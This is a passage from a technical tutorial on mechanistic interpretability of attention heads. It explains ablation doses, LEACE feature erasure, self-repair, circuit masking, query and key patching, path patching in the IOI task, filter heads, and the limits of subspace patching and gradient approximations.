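$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i+1} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Making the attention weights equal removes everything the queries and keys contribute, including any preference for distance, so it cannot isolate the effect of one feature. Equal weights may also be unusual for the head. For example, a head that normally sends most of its attention to a start token when nothing matches would instead add a mixture of all earlier values to the residual stream.

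The most specific of the four ablations removes one feature from the vectors that enter $W_K$ or $W_Q$ and leaves the input to $W_V$ unchanged. For the invented head, removing grammatical number from the input to $W_K$ would give the words "keys" and "cabinet" equal scores.

### What to put in its place

Removing an activation always means putting another value there. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. If an activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ by $v$ gives a dose of

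$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt's own value in place, −1 puts in the partner's value, and 0 removes the difference between them.

Suppose an activation is 3 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular. The replacements then have these doses:

| Replacement | Value | Dose in the plural prompt | Dose in the singular prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
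| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From a plural prompt | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| From a singular prompt | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation doubles the number signal in both prompts and reverses it in the plural one, so it does not remove the signal here. The mean works because it lies halfway between the two values, but it would not work for every pair. If the activations were 2.6 and 2.2, replacing them with the same mean of 2 would again give doses of −2 and 2.

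Resampling uses values that the component does produce, though they may not fit the rest of the prompt. The result also depends on which prompt the value comes from, since a value from another plural prompt would leave the plural signal intact. Researchers therefore have to average over many samples or choose the other prompt deliberately, as in patching.

### Erasing a feature

Removing a single feature requires knowing which directions to change. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, repeats probing and deletion because one round often doesn't remove the whole feature. For grammatical number, $\delta$ is the average vector of plural nouns minus the average vector of singular nouns. A probe's direction may not be parallel to $\delta$, because it also depends on how the vectors vary within each group. Removing the probe's direction can then leave part of $\delta$ for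 the next probe to detect.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that erases the feature in one step. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the feature better than one that ignores the vector. Among all edits of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

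$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction in which they vary at all. $P$ then projects onto the directions that vary together with the feature. For a feature with two values there is at most one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

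$$r(x) = x - c(x)\,\delta, \qquad c(x) = \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+} \delta}$$

The number $c(x)$ measures how far $x$ lies towards the plural side. After the edit, plural and singular nouns have the same average vector, $\mu$. If their averages were already equal, LEACE would change nothing.

When the researcher knows whether each noun is plural, the variant oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit. With two classes, it subtracts the noun's class average and adds the overall average, so all plural nouns move by the same vector. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the feature while optimizing a linear edit of limited rank to prevent this.

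Erasure can also damage related features. If plural nouns in the sample are subjects more often than singular ones, $\delta$ contains some information about being a subject. After erasure, the head might attend differently because it has lost that information. To avoid this, one can balance the sample or use SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label, such as "is a subject".

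### Erasing it from the keys alone

To apply LEACE to keys, one fits it to the vectors that enter $W_K$, after normalisation, and sends the edited vectors only to $W_K$. The queries and values still use the original vectors. In a model without rotary position encoding, the score for positions $i$ and $j$ then falls by

$$s_{ij} - s'_{ij} = c(x_j)\, \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \delta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The change is the product of how plural the key's token is and how strongly the query responds to the plural direction. If the change is zero for every query, the head does not read this direction. If it is nonzero but the same for singular and plural verbs, the head prefers one grammatical number in its keys but does not match it with the verb's number. With rotary encoding, the edit comes before the rotation, and $W_{QK}$ is replaced by the matrix for the distance between the tokens.

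LEACE suits this purpose because an attention score is a linear function of the key's input for a fixed query. After the edit, plural and singular nouns therefore get the same average score from any fixed query. This does not guarantee equal attention. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that members of groups with equal averages can still rank differently. Suppose three plural nouns score 1, 1 and −2, and three singular nouns all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a plural noun outscores a singular one in two-thirds of pairs. The softmax would also give the plural nouns more total attention, because it weights high scores disproportionately. One should therefore check the attention weights as well as the average scores.

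### Self-repair

An ablation may have little effect on the output because other components make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues had already noticed this when they removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and "backup" heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when that output is replaced, here with outputs from 15 other prompts.

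The total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because removing it can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the answer's logit, lowered it less. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cannot explain this compensation, because DeepMind trained the model without it.

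Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many late-layer heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, and removing a head sometimes even improved the prediction.

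Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the other contributions. Another part came from neurons that normally counteract earlier outputs. Heads can also counteract earlier outputs. When the name movers are removed in the IOI task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally work against them.

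Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one, at least for the units they studied. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the measured effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. For doses from −1 to 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

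$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 units and negative for 52 of these. A unit with a negative slope already counteracts the earlier neurons in the intact model, so its contribution rises as their signal weakens, without any mechanism having to detect the damage or switch on. The researchers also used the fitted lines to predict the contributions at doses of ½ and −½, which they had left out of the fit. The median error was 9% of each unit's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

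The researchers selected these units because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the shares may not hold for other units. The only other task they tested was IOI in GPT-2 small, where seven of ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured how much the IOI backups matter. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs reduced the difference by a further 0.57.

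These eight heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, although Gong and colleagues call such backups dormant. Their contribution also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. This is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account, because a unit with a negative slope can still support the answer initially.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head from the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. This figure fell to about 40% when they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were not just responding to any disturbance of that size. In other circuits, the growth in a head's effect agreed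 only weakly with how much it repaired (an average rank correlation of 0.12).

Compensation also occurs without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect emerged during pretraining. It was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the IOI backups.

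Self-repair is a bigger problem for testing whether the model uses a feature than for testing whether a head reads it. If erasing grammatical number from a head's keys changes its scores, later components can't undo that change, because they act after the head has attended. A researcher should therefore measure the scores as well as the output. If the output doesn't change, freezing the later components, as Gong and colleagues did, can show whether they compensated for the erasure.

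### Focused attention without a measurable effect

A head can attend selectively even though removing it makes little difference. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found an example in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. They studied the three heads per layer that attend between groups of columns. They measured how focused each head was by the entropy of its attention, scaled from 0 (all attention on one group) to 1 (equal attention to all groups).

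In one of the two artificial datasets, the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$. Two heads in the first layer were equally focused, each with an entropy of 0.22. Ablating one changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any other head, while ablating the other had almost no effect. In the second dataset, the target was the square of the sum of 50 numbers. The two heads in this layer again had similar entropies (0.22 and 0.24) but very different ablation effects.

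Focused attention is therefore weak evidence that the model needs a head. But the second head may still be useful. The researchers ablated it alone, so another head may have compensated. They also do not specify what they replaced a head's output with. Entropy measures only how concentrated attention is, so the study does not show which features either head reads.

### Damage from the disturbance itself

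A large effect can also mislead, because an ablation may give later layers a combination of activations that they never encounter in normal use, which alone may change the output. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, for example, the responses were linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and levelled off below −1. Zero ablation can easily fall outside this range.

Rushing and Nanda found that ablation had side effects even in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation can respond to the loss of a head. They ablated one such head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation then enlarged the rest of the stream vector on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been increasing it.

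*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a control for this problem in an image model. The researchers compare the ablation with disturbances of the same size in the same place that are unrelated to what the block had computed. One version also preserves the size of the change in each channel and alters only the signs. If the ablation does more damage than these disturbances, the lost information probably mattered.

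The same control would work for erasing a feature from keys, but the random change should match the erasure in size after $W_K$ is applied. $W_K$ discards most dimensions of its input, so most of a random change to the residual stream would never reach the key. If the two changes were matched only in the stream, almost any real feature would look important.

### Circuits chosen under one fixed mask

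The effect of an ablation also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Researchers often look for a circuit by finding a small set of parts that still gives the right answer when everything else is ablated. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how reliable this method is in the model whose weights they had split into rank-one parts.

After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts alone, with all others off, raised this to 0.895. The researchers then let each part outside this six-part circuit take any strength between zero and normal, and used an optimiser to find the strengths that worsened the prediction most. The probability fell below 0.0005. When they required the circuit to withstand such adversarial strengths from the start, the search kept 150 parts.

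| Circuit | Probability of "her", other parts off | Probability of "her", other parts set adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.443 |

With the other parts off, both circuits predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts promote "her" but do not hold back other computations that favour different words. Turning those computations off hides this failure. Under adversarial masking, even the larger circuit gives "her" a lower probability than the full model does, so it is incomplete too.

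The small circuit would be especially misleading about attention. Its value and output parts carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", but it has no query or key parts. The larger circuit includes a key part at "princess", and this part is important on almost every token. The researchers conclude that the model attends to "princess" here simply because it is the previous token. The head therefore moves the information that "princess" is female without using it to choose where to attend.

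The choice of mask also affects ablations within a circuit. In the "< u , v" example, removing what the second layer's attention writes at "v" nearly eliminated the full model's prediction of ">". Within a circuit of 158 parts, the same removal left the probability of ">" close to 1 when the parts outside the circuit were off, but reduced it to 0.021 under adversarial masking.

However, adversarial masks can be too strict a test. They may exploit small interactions between parts that would otherwise almost never matter, and they can put the model in states that no text produces. The complete set of parts also fails if the search continues long enough. The KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between its output and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness to require,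 but they suggest that an explanation should at least hold up under the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about.

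## Evidence from patching

Patching replaces a value in a head with one from a run on another prompt (the donor prompt), so it can test a more specific prediction than ablation, which only removes information. If a head's query contains the request "find a fruit", copying that query into a prompt where the task is to find a vehicle should make the head attend to a fruit. Ablating the vehicle request could only make the head attend less to the vehicle.

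### What each patch isolates

A researcher can patch a head's output, its attention pattern, its query, its keys or its values. In the example here, the original prompt is "The keys to the cabinet were" and the donor is "The key to the cabinets was". The invented head from the worked example gives 0.963 of its attention to the second word in both prompts, because that is the only noun that agrees with the verb. The table compares where the head attends after each patch and which noun's information it carries to the verb.

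| Taken from the donor | Word with most attention | Noun carried to the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Second | "keys" |
| Query | Fifth | "cabinet" |
| Keys | Fifth | "cabinet" |
| Query and keys, or the attention pattern | Second | "keys" |
| Values | Second | "key" |
| Keys and values | Fifth | "cabinets" |
| Output | Second | "key" |

Patching the output has the same result here as patching the values, so an output patch cannot show whether the queries and keys had any effect. Patching the attention pattern changes nothing, because the head attends to the second word in both prompts, even though the query and keys that produce the pattern differ. A pattern patch tests whether the choice of positions matters. It cannot show whether the query or the keys were responsible, because the patched pattern is computed from the donor's query and keys together.

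A query patch leaves the keys and values unchanged, so any shift in attention comes from the query. In this example, the query patch and the key patch each move the attention to the fifth word, and the two together move it back. If the head preferred plural nouns regardless of the verb, the key patch would move its attention, the query patch would not, and both together would have the same effect as the key patch alone. Patching each side separately and then both together can therefore distinguish matching from a constant preference.

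Patching keys and values together can change both where a head attends and what it copies from there. The invented head then copies "cabinets", which is plural like the original noun "keys". A test that measured only the noun's number would show no change, even though the head attends to a different word. In other cases the model's prediction does change, but we can't tell whether the head attended to a different place or copied different content from the same place. Patching a whole stream vector at an earlier token has the same drawback, because later heads compute both keys and values from it.

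### Path patching and the name movers

Patching a head's output also changes the input to every later component. For their 2022 study of the IOI task, Wang and colleagues wanted to know which input of which later head an earlier head acts on, and they developed path patching to find out. To measure how an earlier head affects a later head's query, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the donor prompt, and store all activations.
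2. Run the original prompt again with the earlier head's output from the donor. Freeze the outputs of all other heads at their original values, but recompute the feed-forward layers and the normalisation.
3. Record the query that the later head computes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query, and let everything after it respond.

The donors were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so they had no repeated name and no single correct answer. Starting from the logits, the researchers found the three name movers, then patched the paths from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. The four inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues later studied had the largest effects. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first mention of the repeated name and less to the correct name.

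Wang and colleagues did not run the same test on the name movers' keys and values. They set the values aside because these heads seemed simply to copy names, and the keys because the right name comes early in the sentence, where the model has little information about the task. This argument is reasonable for the key at "Mary" but weaker for the key at the second "John", because by then earlier heads have detected that the name is a repeat. The experiment shows that the queries matter, but not whether some keys do too.

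The researchers did compare the inputs for other heads in the circuit. The inhibition heads depended mostly on their values, less on their keys and not measurably on their queries. The circuit's induction heads depended on the keys at the token after the first "John", where two previous-token heads had written information. Patching paths to the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

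To find out what information the inhibition heads pass to the name movers, the researchers replaced the inhibition heads' outputs with those from donor prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both. The table gives the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name.

| Repeated name in the donor | Same position as in the original | Position swapped with the other name |
|---|---|---|
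| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two changes have roughly independent effects. If $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the difference is about $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, with an average error of 7% of the original value, so position matters more than the name. Lengthening the start of the donor sentences barely changed the result (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions rather than their place in the text.

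These patches replaced the inhibition heads' entire outputs, which also reach components other than the name movers. However, the two signals together accounted for all of the average difference between the name movers' attention to the right name and their attention to the first mention of the repeated name.

### Rotation, normalisation and shared keys

In a model with rotary position encoding (RoPE), a query patch can move positional information as well as content. Suppose the donor's query comes from position $i'$ and goes into position $i$ of the original prompt. Patching before or after the rotation then gives different scores, here before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$:

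$$\text{before: } q'^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j \qquad\qquad \text{after: } q'^\top R_{j-i'}\, k_j$$

Here $q'$ and $k_j$ are the vectors before rotation. If the donor prompt is ten tokens longer, a query patched after the rotation produces scores as if every key were ten tokens further away than it is. A head that matches content could then miss its target, and a head that tends to attend at a certain distance could attend to the wrong token.

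Sen Sharma and colleagues avoid this by storing the queries before the rotation and letting the model rotate them for their new position. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patch after the rotation but use prompt pairs that align token by token, so both queries have the same rotation.

Normalisation matters mainly when one patches part of a vector. In models that normalise each query, replacing a whole query gives the same result whether one does it before or after normalisation. Replacing only the components along some directions before normalisation also rescales the other components. The same happens when the stream vector is normalised, so path patching recomputes that normalisation.

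Shared keys cause another problem. The model in Gandikota and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so replacing a key changes the scores of four heads. The researchers therefore leave the stored keys alone. Instead, they recompute the tested head's attention scores using the original query and the donor's keys, and put these scores into that head only.

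### Moving the request and the layout separately

Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct takes images as well as text. Gandikota and colleagues showed it a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside one of the shapes. The donor prompt had the same four shapes in a different order, with four new letters, and asked about a different shape.

Suppose the original question asks about the star and the donor's asks about the heart. The researchers built the pairs so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter. If a patch moved only the request, the model should name the letter in the original image's heart. If it moved only the layout, the model should name the letter in the panel where the donor image has its star. Copying the donor's answer would produce another letter.

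They patched heads at the word for the shape, choosing the heads on one set of pairs and testing them on 500 others.

| Taken from the donor | What should happen | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Finds the donor's shape in the original image | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | Finds the original shape in the donor's layout | 83.1% |
| Both, for the 10 heads in the two sets | Finds the donor's shape in the donor's layout | 95.0% |
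| Image values of the same 10 heads | The original answer | 96.8% |

In every row, the letter itself comes from the original image. Equally large sets of random heads produced the expected change in at most 0.1% of cases. These results are strong evidence of matching, because the query determines which feature these heads match, the keys determine where they match it, and changing each has the predicted effect. The values of these heads carry the location, not the letter, and other heads later use that location to retrieve the letter.

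In 8.1% of cases, the query patch made the model answer with the letter at the donor's location, as if the patch had moved the result of the search as well as the request. This happened because these heads are spread over several layers, and the earlier ones have already written the location into the stream by the time the later ones compute their queries. The researchers also ranked heads by how much their queries moved the request minus how much they moved the location. This method needed 128 heads, but patching their queries moved the request in 94.5% of cases and the location in none.

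The same heads also handled questions about colours and kinds of object, without a new search for heads. For "the red star", patching only the queries at the colour word changed the colour the model looked for in 78.6% of cases, and patching only the queries at the shape word changed the shape in 85.9%.

### Filter heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues' work on filter heads is the most extensive query-patching study of lists in ordinary text. Their prompts contain a short list of items, such as a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, followed by a request for the fruit. They take the query from the colon after "Answer". In the head with the largest effect in Llama 3.3 70B, they copied the query from a prompt requesting a fruit into a prompt with a new list and a request for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

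Patching a single head often did not change the model's answer, because other filter heads still had the original request and self-repair could also counteract the patch. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select a small set of heads that together had the greatest effect. The training objective rewarded raising the logit of the item that fitted the donor's request and penalised including more heads. The mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Although the search did not use attention weights, the selected heads' combined attention went to the items that fitted the request.

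The score is the share of prompts for which the patched model gives the item requested in the donor prompt the highest probability of any item in the list. The researchers used requests for types of object to find the heads, then tested the same heads on other requests.

| What the donor asks for | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| A type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person with a certain profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
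| A landmark in a certain country | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person of a certain nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| A word that rhymes with another | 0.041 | 0.018 |

In Llama, the score for objects stayed near 0.8 when the list contained seven wrong items. Two smaller models, Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, scored 0.826 and 0.856.

The query could also contain the donor's answer. If it encoded "plum", it would be more similar to the key for "apple" than to the one for "watch", and the patch would appear to work even if the query held no general notion of fruit. To test this, the researchers used donors that asked for a fruit but listed none. The score was still 0.80. Adding the queries for two categories gave a query that found an item from either one, with a score of 0.65.

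They also tested the keys by patching the query, then swapping the keys of the item that fitted the donor's request and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. As with the image panels, the answer depended on both the query and the keys. Lee and colleagues also moved attention, though not all of it, by swapping a few key directions in filter heads.

### Where the filter heads transfer and where they fail

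The request transferred well between languages and between list formats. In Gemma 2 27B, the researchers took queries from prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai and put them into prompts in each of these languages. All 25 scores were between 0.760 and 0.852. Moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists gave scores between 0.799 and 0.826. Llama was similarly robust to both changes.

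Patching failed almost completely for rhymes, and the heads' attention also failed to pick out the right items in tasks about spelling or alphabetical order. The filter heads therefore seem to compare meanings rather than all properties of a word. For nationalities and landmarks, the relevant information may be missing from the keys. Adding an instruction before the list to recall each person's nationality raised Llama's score from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670.

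The score in Gemma fell sharply, to 0.055, when the question came before the list. The researchers suggest that with this order the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that fit, so at the end it only has to find the mark. They tested this in Llama by replacing each item's stream vectors with vectors from a neutral text, which removed any marks. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last.

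The researchers also planted the mark on a wrong item, using residual stream vectors from a prompt in which that item was the right answer. When the question came first, Llama chose the marked item if the accompanying patch at the end of the prompt was in an early layer. A low score for a query patch therefore does not show that the model ignores the category, because it may have made the comparison earlier, at another token.

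Queries could also carry the position of the donor's answer. Some failed patches made Llama choose the item in that position in the new list. As in the image model, later heads' queries may include what earlier heads have found. The researchers reduced the position information by averaging queries from several versions of the donor with the answer in different places. This raised scores by 7 to 10 points.

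The heads also mattered for some tasks and not others. When the researchers let the 79 heads carry information to the last token only from the start token, accuracy at choosing an item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they restricted random heads in the same way. The heads they had found for counting items mattered much less, since blocking them left accuracy at 89.8%. Accuracy at saying whether any item fitted remained at 98.6%.

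### How many directions does the request need?

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether they needed to patch the heads' full queries. They split each head's query–key matrix by singular value decomposition, trained a mask to choose some of the singular directions, and took only the query's values along those directions from the donor. This calculation left out RoPE.

| Directions used | Types of object | Professions |
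|---|---|---|
| Selected from all heads | 0.627 | 0.420 |
| Selected from heads before layer 52 | 0.811 | 0.773 |
| Selected from the filter heads only | 0.766 | 0.752 |

The researchers trained the mask on types of object, so professions test whether it works outside the training distribution. The directions in the filter heads scored almost as well on professions (0.752) as on objects (0.766). These scores do not use averaged queries. Averaging adds 7 to 10 points, so full queries without it would probably score about 0.76 to 0.79 for objects, which means the selected directions lose little. Dropping the directions in later layers improved the results, so the mask had selected some that worked against the transfer. The mask's selection of a direction is therefore not enough to show that the direction carries the request.

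### Four answer labels in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had earlier compressed both queries and keys in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. They found "correct letter" heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and copy it.

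The researchers first split each query and key into its average over many questions and a remainder:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta k + \delta q \cdot \delta k$$

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they cannot affect the choice between them. The third would represent a preference for some labels regardless of the query. The researchers found that only the fourth term contained significant information about the right label. The heads therefore match something that varies in the query with something that varies in the key.

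Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the directions in which the remainders varied most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variance in each head. To test whether these were enough, they took the label keys and the final query from a donor question, kept only their variation around the averages along these three directions, and calculated the attention weights. They then put these weights into the original question at the last token. The effect on the model's loss was the same as with the full queries and keys.

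Three directions are also what one would expect for this task, because four points have at most three independent directions around their average. The keys for A, B, C and D did form the corners of a tetrahedron. The result shows that the heads need little of their 128-dimensional query–key space to distinguish four labels, but not what those directions represent. The test is also less specific than a query patch, because it patches in an attention pattern computed from both the donor's queries and its keys.

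To find out what the directions represent, the researchers changed the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between answers with other separators, or removing the introduction, made little difference. When the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were closer to their averages.

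This suggests a mixture of a general feature for an item's place in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly and these heads did not seem to contribute, so this test provides little evidence about the directions. The researchers could partly rule out position in the text because the original and donor questions had different lengths.

### Patching a subspace and the illusion dispute

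These experiments, like Lee and colleagues' key swaps, patch part of a vector and leave the rest in place. A successful patch suggests that the patched subspace contains the feature the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a patch can succeed for another reason. The subspace may combine two directions, one that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching then activates a pathway that the model was not using.

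An attention head can have the same problem. Suppose that plural nouns have strength 1 along a unit direction $u$ in the stream and singular nouns have −1, but the head's key matrix maps $u$ to zero. A perpendicular unit direction $d$ raises the attention score by 4 points for each unit of strength, but has strength zero on every noun. Replacing the whole vector of a singular noun with that of a plural one does not change the score, because only $u$ changes. Now patch along $(u+d)/\sqrt 2$ instead:

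| | Strength along $u$ | Strength along $d$ | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun, unpatched | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole vector from a plural noun | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch along $(u+d)/\sqrt 2$ | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The head does not read number, even though the subspace patch makes it look as if it does. A method that searches for directions with the expected effect, such as distributed alignment search, could well find this one. Makelov and colleagues reported real examples in the IOI task and factual recall. They also described a subspace in the IOI circuit that they considered genuine, located where earlier circuit analysis had found the feature.

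Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The breadth of the definition matters for attention heads because a key matrix discards most of the stream's dimensions, so almost any direction in the stream has some part that the head does not read. Having an unread part is therefore no objection to a patch unless the effect depends on that part. One can check this by removing the unread part from the direction and patching again. In the example, this leaves only $d$, which is zero in both prompts, so the effect disappears. If the head does read number along the direction, most of the effect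 should remain.

One can also patch the whole vector at the same place. If this has no effect but patching a small subspace does, the subspace patch may have activated something unusual, though the whole vector could also contain other features that cancel the effect. A third check is whether the strengths after the patch occur in ordinary text. In the example, no noun has a strength of 1 along $d$.

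Patching keys or queries after the weight matrices are applied removes the directions that these matrices discard. This only partly solves the problem, because a key can still vary along directions that don't affect its dot product with any query.

This objection applies less to the low-dimensional results for filter heads and Chinchilla. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave the head the donor prompt's strength along each singular direction they selected, so a direction with the same strength in both prompts would not change. Lieberum and colleagues chose directions by how much the queries and keys varied, rather than by the effect of patching them, and found the same effect with full vectors. They noted that choosing directions this way makes artificial solutions less likely but may miss directions that matter and vary little.

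### Controls

Even patching a whole query can have an effect simply because it disturbs the model. The best protection is to predict a result that disturbance alone would rarely produce. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore made sure that the donor's answer, the original answer and the item the patch should select were all different, so that a model that copied the donor's answer or kept its own would count as a failure.

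Shuffling the donors is another control. If queries taken from requests for a tool make a head attend to a fruit as often as queries taken from requests for a fruit, the effect does not depend on what was requested. A donor that asks for the same category as the original, but has different items, should leave the head attending to the same item as before.

Patching random heads shows how much an arbitrary patch of the same size would do. Gandikota and colleagues drew each random head from the same layer as the one it replaced. Random heads are easy to outperform, however, because most heads contribute little to a given task. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested heads with other known roles. Function-vector heads, which represent a task shown through examples, lie in similar layers to the filter heads, and only seven heads belonged to both groups. Patching 79 function-vector heads scored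 0.002, which is better evidence that the result is specific to filter heads than the score of 0.00 for random heads.

An experiment that patches only some directions of a query or key can use random subspaces as controls, provided that patching them changes the vector as much as patching the tested subspace does.

The direction of the patch also limits what it can show. In the IOI study, the donors lacked the information needed for the answer, so a worse result showed that the model had depended on the patched path. Lieberum and colleagues did the reverse, copying activations from a question with a given answer into another question. This shows which activations are enough to produce that answer. They point out that this method identifies a cross-section of the circuit and can miss earlier components, because the patched activations already contain the results of those components.

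### Gradient approximations

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, so patching each one separately requires thousands of runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a few runs. If $a$ is an original activation, $a'$ the donor's and $L$ the quantity of interest, such as a difference between two logits, then

$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

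The estimate relies on the output changing at the same rate all the way from $a$ to $a'$. For queries and keys, the rate often varies because of the softmax. When one token already receives nearly all the attention, small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change can move all the attention elsewhere.

The invented head shows how large the error is. In "The keys to the cabinet were", replacing the query from "were" with one from "was" lowers the score of "keys" from 5 to 1 and raises the score of "cabinet" from 1 to 5.

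| | Weight on "keys" | Weight on "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.963 | 0.018 |
| Gradient estimate after the patch | 0.752 | 0.155 |
| Actual result of the patch | 0.018 | 0.963 |

According to the estimate, the head still attends mainly to "keys", but it actually switches to "cabinet". The error grows with the original difference between the scores, so the method is least reliable for heads whose attention is most concentrated on one token.

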